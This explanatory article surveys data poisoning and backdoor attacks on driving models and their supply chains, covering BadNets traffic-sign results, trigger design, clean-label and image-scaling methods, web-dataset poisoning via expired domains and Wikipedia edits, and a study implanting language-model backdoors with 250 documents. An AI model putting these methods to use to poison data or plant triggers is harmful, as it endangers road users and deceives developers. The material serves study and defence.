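# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine-learning models in vehicles and their supply chains

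## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and how do they threaten a driving model?

Data poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as an object, a pattern, a phrase, a manoeuvre or an operating condition. Without the trigger, a backdoored model works much like a clean one. Poisoning the training data is the most common way to implant a backdoor, but someone who controls the training or can edit the finished model can also implant one.

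Data poisoning and backdoors threaten vehicles because cars increasingly depend on trained models to interpret the road and, in some systems, to choose how to drive. To save money, developers of neural networks also use outside datasets, computing services and ready-made models, which leaves them with less control over training. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), traces the backdoor threat to this loss of control.

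### The parts of a driving system

A driving system turns sensor readings into movement in several steps. Perception finds lanes, signs, vehicles and pedestrians in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

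Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, treat prediction as part of perception and add other layers, including localisation, which determines the vehicle's position on a map. They judge that AI plays a predominant role in localisation, perception and planning, and a somewhat smaller one in control, where feedback controllers work out the steering and braking inputs. Poisoned training data therefore matters most for the steps between the sensors and the controller.

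Engineers have traditionally built these steps as separate modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers this an advantage because each module has a clear technical objective and its failures are comparatively easy to interpret. However, errors carry over from one module to the next, a weakness that *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) also attributes to modular designs. If a detector mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the planner can work as designed and still take the car through the junction without stopping.

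An end-to-end system is trained as a whole, from sensor data to planned path, for the final driving task. Many such systems keep recognisable internal stages for perception and prediction, as Guan and colleagues point out, but the training couples these stages to the plan. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that end-to-end models are displacing modular pipelines as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy. Where this happens, an attacker who alters driving data does not need to make the model misread a sign first, because the altered examples can directly change the planned path.

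### How developers train, check and deploy a model

A sign detector starts from thousands of photographs in which people have drawn a box around each sign and recorded its type. The box and the type are the label. The network itself contains a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights, and training sets them so that the network's outputs come as close as possible to the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the procedure in this form:

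Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, zᵢ is its label, and F(xᵢ; Θ) is the output of a network with weights Θ. The loss function L measures the distance between output and label, and training searches for the weights Θ* with the smallest total loss. The formula doesn't check whether labels are true, so training adjusts the weights to fit a stop sign labelled "speed limit" in the same way it fits a correctly labelled one.

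In a planning model's training data, the label can be a human driver's action. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes imitation learning, which pairs the sensor data from each moment with what an expert driver did and trains the model to reproduce that action. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to a reward for the results of its own actions.

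Training a large network from scratch often takes weeks of computation on many processors, according to Gu and colleagues. Developers can instead start with a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained, and fine-tune it by training it further on data for their own task. Fine-tuning may leave many of the original weights unchanged.

Before deployment, the developer validates the model on labelled examples held out of training and accepts it if the share of correct answers reaches a set target. Planning models need further tests. An open-loop test scores the model on recorded data, while a closed-loop test lets its outputs control a real or simulated vehicle. Guan and colleagues warn that open-loop errors often do not measure collision avoidance or recovery from the model's own mistakes. Once deployed, the model processes new inputs that have no recorded correct answer.

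### Three aims of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim and illustrates each with a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs.

Indiscriminate poisoning degrades the whole model. The attacker adds or changes enough training examples to shift the boundary between the two kinds of sign, so the model misclassifies ordinary stop signs. Ordinary validation exposes this because the held-out examples also include ordinary stop signs. For that reason, Cinà and colleagues consider the attack unfeasible when a customer outsources the training. They also leave open whether it can seriously damage deep neural networks in practice, since the published attacks on such networks assume control over a large part of the training set. A variant called "sponge" poisoning would get past an accuracy check because it slows the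 model's predictions rather than aiming to make them wrong.

Targeted poisoning causes a model to make errors on specific inputs the attacker chose in advance. For example, the model might misread one particular stop sign, which the attacker does not have to touch, while still reading other signs correctly. Validation reveals the error only if the held-out examples include that sign or a very similar one. Traffic makes this attack harder because the error has to occur under varying light and camera angles, which the attacker cannot control.

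In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and gives them a label the attacker chooses. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, often from a small share of the data. For example, it may learn to classify any stop sign that carries the trigger as a speed limit sign.

Ordinary validation misses the backdoor because the held-out examples do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor behaviour never appears and adds no errors to the measured accuracy. A larger validation set without the trigger would not help. In a preliminary experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that their backdoors raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the trigger was present, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit in more than 99.9% of cases.

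Researchers accordingly report two figures for a backdoored model. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them as probabilities over a test set:

- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

In these expressions, f is the model, x is a test input with the true label y, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants. A third figure, the poisoning rate, is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. For an object detector, success may mean a missed object or a wrong class, so success rates from different studies are often not comparable. A developer can measure clean accuracy at any time, but needs the trigger, which only the attacker knows, to measure the attack success rate.

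### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples

A sticker on a sign can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker changes at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites researchers who fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

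Adversarial examples and backdoors differ mainly in when the attacker acts. An attacker using an adversarial example targets a finished model and needs no access to its data or training, but does need knowledge of the model, a chance to query it, or a similar model to practise on. A backdoor requires access before deployment, but lets the attacker choose the trigger freely. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) compares the two attacks in terms of features, meaning patterns that the model treats as evidence for a certain class. To make an adversarial example, an attacker has to analyse the model to find such a feature, whereas a backdoor attacker adds one during training.

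Attackers usually have to craft an adversarial example for each input, while a single backdoor trigger can work on any input, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020). The distinction is not strict, because researchers have also made universal patches that fool backdoor-free models on many images. Anyone may find and use a backdoor-free model's adversarial examples, but the backdoors constructed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) respond only to inputs made with a secret key.

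NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. To attack a driving model, this generally means tampering with the data or the model first and later placing the trigger in front of the vehicle's sensors. *Blind Backdoors* mentions exceptions in which the attacker does not have to modify the input. If the trigger occurs naturally in traffic, the attacker does not need to place it but cannot control when the backdoor acts.

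### Three levels of access

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, identify data, model and input as the attack surfaces of a vehicle's vision system. Adversarial examples exploit only the input, while a backdoor enters through the data or the model. Li and colleagues observe that the developer has fewer ways to defend against a backdoor as the attacker's access grows.

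In some attacks, the attacker can only add or change some of the training samples, and the developer controls everything else. A poisoned public dataset is the clearest example. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, separates these attackers from those who also control the training. Attacks limited to the data leave the developer in the strongest position, because the developer can inspect the data, the training procedure and the finished model.

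**Controlling the training.** A developer may send a clean dataset to an outside computing service, which returns a trained model. A malicious service can change the data, the labels and the training settings. Li and colleagues point out that the customer would notice a change to the network's structure. The customer cannot see which data the service used, but can still examine the returned model or fine-tune it on trusted data.

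**Altering the finished weights.** An attacker can also plant a backdoor by modifying the model directly, without poisoning any data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) treats this as a separate route to a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues describe cases that range from edited model files to a single flipped bit in the memory of the device that runs the model. Inspecting the training set cannot reveal such a change, because the data may be clean. Some suppliers offer a model only as an online service, which also prevents the developer from modifying it.

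### The BadNets traffic-sign experiment

Li and colleagues describe *BadNets* as the first backdoor attack in deep learning. In that 2017 paper, Gu and colleagues at New York University considered a customer who outsources the training of a network and accepts the result if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out data. A malicious trainer can alter the training in any way but must return a network with the structure the customer specified.

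For the traffic-sign test, the researchers used Faster R-CNN, a leading object detector at the time. One part of this network extracts features from the image, another proposes regions that may contain an object, and a third classifies each region. The training data came from a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each roughly the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The researchers digitally added a trigger to stop signs in the training images, changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit", and trained a separate detector for each trigger.

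| Detector | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The last column shows the attack success rate, which was above 90% for every trigger. Gu and colleagues considered the backdoored detectors' average clean accuracy close enough to the honest detector's to pass validation. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker had chosen as the false answer, fell by 3.6 to 12 percentage points. A developer who compared the accuracy for each class with that of an honest detector might well have noticed the drop.

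In a second version of the attack, the researchers gave signs with the yellow square a randomly chosen wrong label. The backdoored detector classified only 1.3% of such signs correctly, against 82.0% for the honest detector. This comparison helps separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the sticker, which might cause errors in any detector. The researchers also found groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Part of the backdoor's effect persisted after they retrained the network for Swedish signs.

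Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a single photographed sign, and the detector's output did not go to a planner or a vehicle. The researchers wrote that such an error could lead a car to drive through an intersection without stopping, but they did not test this.

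## Where in the vehicle supply chain can data or models be tampered with?

In the BadNets experiment, one malicious company trained the whole model, but more than one company usually works on a model for a production car. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Hamon and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts dedicated AI modules and third-party pre-trained models as part of the automotive supply chain. According to Virginia Tech's *Cyber Sentinel* research project, spreading development over many companies is attractive because products reach the market faster and cost less to operate and maintain.

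The table uses a traffic-sign detector as an example and follows it from the first recordings to the updates that car owners receive. A Tier-1 supplier, a company that sells complete systems directly to a carmaker, builds the detector into a front camera. The last column shows whether the attacker has access to only the data, the training, or the finished weights. The companies involved vary between car programmes.

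| Stage | Typical holder | What tampering could do | Level of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet recording | Carmaker or Tier-1 supplier | Add or alter road scenes | Data |
| Purchased or public dataset | Publisher, then the buyer | Alter images or labels before delivery | Data |
| Synthetic data | Operator of the simulator | Generate triggers with false labels | Data |
| Annotation | Contractor | Change boxes and sign types | Data, mainly labels |
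| Pre-trained model | Publisher of the model | Deliver weights that contain a backdoor | Weights |
| Training software and servers | Developer or cloud provider | Change data, settings or the resulting model | Training |
| Tier-1 integration | Tier-1 supplier | Retrain or replace the model before delivery | Training and weights |
| Compression for the chip | Tier-1 supplier or chip maker | Change weights during conversion | Weights |
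| Over-the-air update | Carmaker or Tier-1 supplier | Replace the model in many cars at once | Weights |
| Retraining on fleet data | Carmaker or Tier-1 supplier | Put altered recordings into the next version | Data |

### Recordings, simulators and labels

Test cars and customers' cars record the road, and engineers choose which clips to keep. An employee with write access to the storage could alter both the images and their labels. A stranger could get an object into the recordings by placing it beside a road where the cars drive, but could not control which clips the engineers keep or how annotators label them.

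Datasets that developers buy or download come with the images already chosen and usually labeled. Tampering at the publisher would affect every later customer, while tampering with one developer's copy would affect only that developer.

A simulator can label its images automatically because the scene file contains the position and type of every sign. Someone who altered both the way the simulator draws signs and its labelling code could produce any number of images with triggers and matching false labels. Annotators would probably never look at these images.

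Annotation contractors receive images and return bounding boxes and sign types. An individual annotator can normally change only the labels in their own batch, not the images. They could still mislabel every stop sign that carries a certain common sticker, which might turn that sticker into a backdoor trigger. The contractor's management could do the same across the whole order.

A carmaker can ask a second team to relabel a random sample, but this may miss small-scale tampering. If someone has changed 100 of 100,000 labels and the second team checks 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that the sample will contain none of the changed labels. If the team finds one, it will look much like an ordinary mistake.

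Developers also use models to label data. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of open driving models, datasets and tools includes an automatic labelling pipeline. A backdoor in a labelling model could make it mislabel every image that contains the trigger, even if no annotator is dishonest.

### Datasets collected from the web

Publishers train many pre-trained models on pictures or text from the web, so a carmaker that uses one of these models can depend on web data it never downloaded.

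Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses with labels or captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

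Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. This was targeted poisoning without a trigger, and it worked even though the attacker could not change the captions.

Their other attack relies on timed edits to Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and the copying process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before its turn, and the copy will keep the edit even if a moderator removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, although they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They made no edits themselves. They also searched two image datasets for signs of the expired-domain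 attack and found none.

Six of the image datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change when a file changes, so a downloader can now reject any picture that differs from the original. The check also rejects many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings came without hashes.

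The expired-domain attack does not work on a driving dataset that its publisher distributes as complete files. An attacker would have to alter the publisher's copy or intercept the download.

For text, public comment sections offer another route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a language model's training data. They worked on stored copies of web pages, so they did not post anything on live sites. They multiplied three shares:

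0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters, so a comment would get through on about 0.13% of pages. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in a language model. At their estimated rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place that many.

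The same method showed that advertisements would not work as a route for poisoning, because their content does not appear in the extracted text. Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over another. The models learned this preference, but later training on clean instructions weakened it, especially in the larger models. These results matter most for cars whose voice assistant or driving model is built on a language model.

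### Pre-trained models and the Alpamayo family

A developer who fine-tunes a pre-trained model may have no way to check how the publisher produced its weights. An attacker who tampers with the model before publication cannot control the fine-tuning, so the backdoor has to still work after it. Files on model-sharing sites can also contain malicious code that endangers the developer's computers as well as the model.

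Alpamayo is a prominent family of open driving models that carmakers can build on. NVIDIA (2026) introduced it in January with a model that combines camera images and language to reason about a scene and choose a driving action. NVIDIA invites developers to fine-tune the models, test them, and distil them, which means training smaller models to reproduce their outputs. It names JLR, Lucid and Uber in connection with the family, but this does not establish that any of them has put a model derived from Alpamayo on the road.

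The Alpamayo family has grown quickly. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a product summary from August, lists three models, a simulator, a reinforcement learning framework, the labelling pipeline and open datasets. NVIDIA offers the newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. AutoTechInsight's *Nvidia releases Alpamayo 2 Super open model for commercial autonomous vehicle development* identifies its licence as the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026), developers and researchers have downloaded the models more than 400,000 times. This figure does not show how many carmakers use the models, and it may include repeated downloads by the same team.

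ZigWheels' *NVIDIA launches “Alpamayo” open AI models and tools* describes the original models as "teachers" that NVIDIA did not intend to run directly in production cars. Developers would instead distill a teacher into a smaller model for the car, or train a model on the teacher's labels. Tracing the origin of the car's model would therefore require looking beyond the file in the car. A developer who also uses the simulator and datasets depends on NVIDIA at three stages in the table, so the security of NVIDIA's releases is important, although there is no known case of tampering with them.

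If a car's voice assistant sends its requests to a language model on another company's servers, that company holds the model's weights and can replace them without sending the carmaker anything.

### Training software and the LiteLLM compromise

Training depends on many software packages that developers download from public collections. A malicious package runs with the permissions of the computer it is installed on, so on a training server it might be able to change the data, the training settings or the saved weights.

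LiteLLM is a widely used open-source package that lets software send requests to language models from different providers. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched computers for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own.

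The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM had not locked the scanner to a known version. The scanner also ran in the same environment as the release process, where the passwords for publishing new versions were stored, so a compromised copy could read them.

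Chang's blog post for the automotive security company VicOne, *AI Supply Chain Attacks Are Here*, cites an estimate that the malicious versions were downloaded more than 40,000 times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked data stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco.

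LiteLLM separated its release steps and began signing some of its releases, but attackers succeeded again on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports that LiteLLM later traced the attack to a master key that someone had published by mistake in May. The team noticed the error but never revoked the key. The attackers used the key to get engineers' access tokens, then triggered the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Early reports had instead suspected a recently patched vulnerability. The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version.

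A compromised package can give attackers a route to a model, but it doesn't prove that anyone altered one. LiteLLM's accounts describe stolen credentials and, in October, tools for running further code, but mention no altered model or dataset. To plant a backdoor in a sign detector, the attackers would still have had to find a carmaker's or supplier's training system among the victims, gain permission to change files there, and poison the data or weights without harming the detector's ordinary accuracy.

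### From the supplier to the car

The carmaker may receive only the finished camera, with the detector already inside. The carmaker's engineers can test the camera's output, but they may not have the training data or be able to inspect the detector's weights. The Tier-1 supplier may itself have bought the detector from a smaller company.

Chang argues that security is weaker among these smaller suppliers. His evidence is indirect, because he compares adoption rates for robotics and automation, which are 51 to 62% among carmakers and Tier-1 suppliers and 23 to 31% further down the chain. He also reports that suppliers suffered 67.3% of the car industry's cyber incidents in early 2022, but that figure covers incidents of every kind.

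Before the detector can run in the camera, engineers compress it for the vehicle's chip, for example by storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes the weights even without tampering, so the compressed file will not match the original. A malicious conversion tool could hide further changes among the expected ones. Tests on the original model would not detect these changes, so the developer also has to test the compressed version.

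Over-the-air updates replace the detector in cars already sold. The car can check a digital signature before installing the file, which stops an outsider who lacks the signing key. The signature gives no protection if the attacker controls the system that prepares and signs the release, as happened at LiteLLM in October.

New recordings from the fleet become training data for the next version of the model, so tampering with them can affect a model that was clean when the car left the factory. In some designs, cars train the model on their own data and send back only the changes to it, which an attacker could also poison. For this reason, Dede and colleagues recommend repeating security assessments of data and models throughout their life.

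### What different attackers could reach

**Insiders** have the most direct access. An engineer at the Tier-1 supplier might be able to change the data, the training and the finished weights, and could check that the backdoor works before delivery. Companies can limit this by dividing the permissions among several people, but this protection can fail if accounts are stolen. In the October attack on LiteLLM, one attacker with two stolen accounts could both request and approve the release.

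**Contractors** have whatever access their work requires. An annotator can change some labels, while a company that trains the model under contract controls the whole process. Simulator operators fall in between, because they produce both images and labels but do not train the model.

**Criminals** can buy expired domains or steal credentials, which may give them access to any stage in the table. Their usual aims give them little reason to alter a sign detector. The Vanguard USA reports that, within about four and a half hours of the October release, the LiteLLM attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen cloud credentials. Wiz associates this pattern with running AI services at the victim's expense. Extortion would be a stronger motive for attacking a carmaker. A gang could threaten to reveal or use a backdoor, but using it on the road would normally require someone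 to place the trigger.

**States** could use the same stolen credentials and have more time and staff to exploit them. They might also place an employee at a supplier or pressure a company within their jurisdiction. Chang lists a North Korean campaign that used fake job interviews to get malicious packages onto AI engineers' computers. The campaign shows one way to reach the people who build models, although Chang does not report that it altered any model.

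## How does a small amount of poisoned data implant a trigger?

Many people and companies in the supply chain could alter only a small part of a training set. This can be enough to implant a trigger because a model learns what a feature means only from the samples that contain it. If a trigger appears in 100 of a million images, the other 999,900 contain no evidence about it.

### The training objective with poisoned samples

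Dividing the total loss that training minimises by the number of samples does not change which weights are best. The resulting average splits into a clean and a poisoned part:

average loss = (1 − ρ) × mean of L(F(x; Θ), z) over clean samples + ρ × mean of L(F(T(x); Θ), t) over poisoned samples

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, and T(x) and t are again the triggered image and the attacker's label. The clean and poisoned parts of the objective rarely conflict, because a model can fit the clean samples by recognising signs and the poisoned samples by recognising the trigger. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses an objective of this form with an extra penalty for large weights.

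Suppose a toy detector only has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, and it gives each image a score. A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one means "speed limit". The ordinary evidence, such as the red octagon, gives a stop sign a score of 4. The trigger lowers that score by w, a weight that starts at zero and can change during training. The attacker has labelled stop signs that carry the trigger as speed-limit signs, so the loss on each poisoned sample is log(1 + exp(4 − w)).

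| w | Score of a stop sign with the trigger | Loss on a poisoned sample | Loss on a clean stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4.02 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.13 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.018 |
| 6 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Increasing w doesn't change the loss on clean stop signs, because w has no effect on an image without the trigger. Training could also reduce the loss on poisoned images by giving the red octagon less weight, but that would raise the loss on clean stop signs, so training on those would counteract the change.

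The loss on a poisoned sample is also steepest at the start, with a steepness of 0.98 at w = 0 and 0.018 at w = 8. If each poisoned sample raises w by a tenth of the current steepness, about 50 of them bring w to 4, where the detector begins to misclassify the sign. In this simplified model, the number would be the same with 5,000 clean samples or 5 million.

### Why a rare trigger works best

The result changes if the trigger also appears on correctly labelled signs. Suppose the attacker chooses a common sticker, and the dataset contains 900 correctly labelled stop signs with that sticker alongside the 100 poisoned ones. The correctly labelled samples now push w down. After training, the detector assigns a 90% probability to "stop sign" when a stop sign has the sticker, which matches the share of correct labels. To make the wrong label more likely than the right one, the attacker would need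 more than 900 poisoned samples.

Two theoretical studies reach a more general version of this result. Flynn and colleagues and *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* both find that a trigger of a given strength works best when it changes the data in the direction where clean samples vary least. For images, such a trigger is a pattern that ordinary photographs rarely contain. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* also proves that if clean data do not vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily faint trigger in that direction can succeed, which helps explain why some triggers work although people cannot see them.

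The two studies reach different conclusions about trigger strength because they make different assumptions. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* uses the same trigger in training and in use, and concludes that stronger triggers make better attacks. Flynn and colleagues let the attacker vary the trigger's strength in training but keep it fixed at the time of use, as it would be for a sticker of a set size on a real sign. They find that the attack success rate peaks at a certain training strength and then declines.

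In the toy example, if the trigger in the training images were very strong, the detector could fit the poisoned samples with a small weight. A fainter trigger on the road would then subtract too little from the score. Flynn and colleagues also observed the peak in an image classifier at a poisoning rate of 5%, although the classifier only had to distinguish two classes of small images.

### Poisoning with wrong and with correct labels

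The toy example uses mislabelled poisoning, as BadNets did. A lane detector's training data has no class to swap, so the attacker redraws a lane boundary in the annotation instead. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, assume that the attacker does not know which detection algorithm the developer will train. The weakness of mislabelled poisoning is that a person who looks at a poisoned image can see that its annotation is wrong.

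Clean-label poisoning avoids this. The simplest version adds the trigger to speed-limit signs and keeps their correct label. However, the detector can already classify these signs without the trigger. In the toy example, a speed-limit sign has a score of −4, so its loss is only 0.018 and it pushes w upwards about 55 times less than a mislabelled stop sign does. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that solve this by subtly distorting the image or generating a new one, to make the ordinary evidence harder to use. If the distortion raised the sign's score from −4 to zero, the push would rise from 0.018 to 0.5.

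**Feature collision** exploits a network's internal representation of an image, a list of numbers called features that its last layers use to classify the image. The attacker takes a correctly labelled image of a speed-limit sign and changes its pixels slightly until its features resemble those of a stop sign with the trigger. A person still sees a speed-limit sign. The network learns to associate those features with "speed limit", and later misclassifies a real stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign. This works most reliably when the developer keeps the feature-extracting layers of a pre-trained model fixed, because training them further can make the two sets of features less similar.

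**Gradient matching** manipulates how a model's weights change during training. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the change in the weights that would reduce the loss fastest. The attacker works out which change would make a model read stop signs with the trigger as speed limits, then adjusts correctly labelled images until ordinary training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. These images don't have to contain the trigger, so checking them for something like a suspicious sticker would not reveal the attack.

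### Images that change when software shrinks them

A camera image usually has more pixels than a network can process, so the training software shrinks it first. Common methods calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. A simple method that reduces both the width and the height to a quarter by copying one pixel from each block of 16 ignores about 94% of the original image. An attacker who knows which pixels the method copies needs to change only those. The full-size picture looks almost unaltered, but the small version can show something else.

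Han and colleagues used this for lane detection. They start from a photograph s₀ of a road that bends right, with correctly drawn lanes. They also take a photograph of a road that bends left and add the trigger, which gives s₁ᵗ. The poisoned image s₀* has to satisfy two aims at once:

minimise ‖s₀* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s₀*) − s₁ᵗ‖

The first term keeps the full-size image close to the original image of the right-hand bend, so an annotator sees no trigger and no mistake. The second term makes the shrunken image resemble the left-hand bend with the trigger. The annotation still describes the right-hand bend, so unlike in feature collision, the network trains on a mislabelled image, which the annotator never saw.

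Han and colleagues checked 21 open-source lane detectors and found that 20 used one of two common scaling methods, which makes it easier for an attacker to guess the method. Scaling methods that average over all the original pixels leave much less room for the attack. The hidden picture would also not appear as intended if the developer cropped the images first or shrank them to a different size.

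The four methods differ in what the attacker has to change and know:

| Method | What the attacker changes | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | Images and labels, or only labels if the trigger is already in the images | The task; no details of the model |
| Feature collision | Images | The layers that extract features, or a close copy of them |
| Gradient matching | Images | Enough about the network and its data to train a similar model |
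| Image scaling | Images | The scaling method and the final image size |

Mislabelling and image scaling need little knowledge of the model, so they suit an outside data supplier. The two methods in between are easier to carry out when the developer builds on a public pre-trained model, because the attacker can download the same model.

### Poisoning rate or number of samples?

Most studies report the poisoning rate. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested an object detector and found that attack success rose with the rate and levelled off above 0.9%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that performed poorly on a vision-language model at a rate of 1% succeeded consistently at about 5%. Success also depends on the dataset. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports near-total success on film reviews at 1 to 2%, but only about 60% on hate-speech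 detection at 10%. When the dataset stays the same size, a higher rate also means more poisoned samples, so tests like these cannot separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the number of poisoned samples.

Early statistical theory dealt mainly with the poisoning rate, ρ. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* gives an upper bound on a backdoored model's loss on triggered inputs. The bound includes the average loss over the whole poisoned dataset divided by ρ. If that average is 0.001, this term is 0.1 at a poisoning rate of 1% but 1 at a rate of 0.1%. The bound therefore guarantees the attacker very little at low rates, because a model could ignore every poisoned sample and still have a small average loss. The theory leaves open whether a backdoor can succeed as the poisoning rate approaches zero.

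*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned sample can be enough to implant a backdoor in linear models and in a basic type of neural network. The attacker must know the size and range of the training data, the learning algorithm and the type of model, but does not need to see the data itself. For the neural networks, the attacker also needs a limit on how sharply the model's output can change near the poisoned sample.

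In the proof for linear classifiers, the required strength of the single poisoned sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean samples. Pixel values have a maximum, so a sample that strong may not be possible in an ordinary photograph. Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker samples worked on real datasets, but they did not study whether a developer would notice them. Their result rules out a universal minimum poisoning rate, but it does not show that one altered image would compromise a driving model.

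### The 250-document experiment

The clearest evidence that the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, as is usual, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

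Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random words. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They placed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random positions in the training data and trained 72 models in total.

An attack counted as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share needed fell by a factor of more than 20 while the number of documents stayed the same.

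Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and again found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

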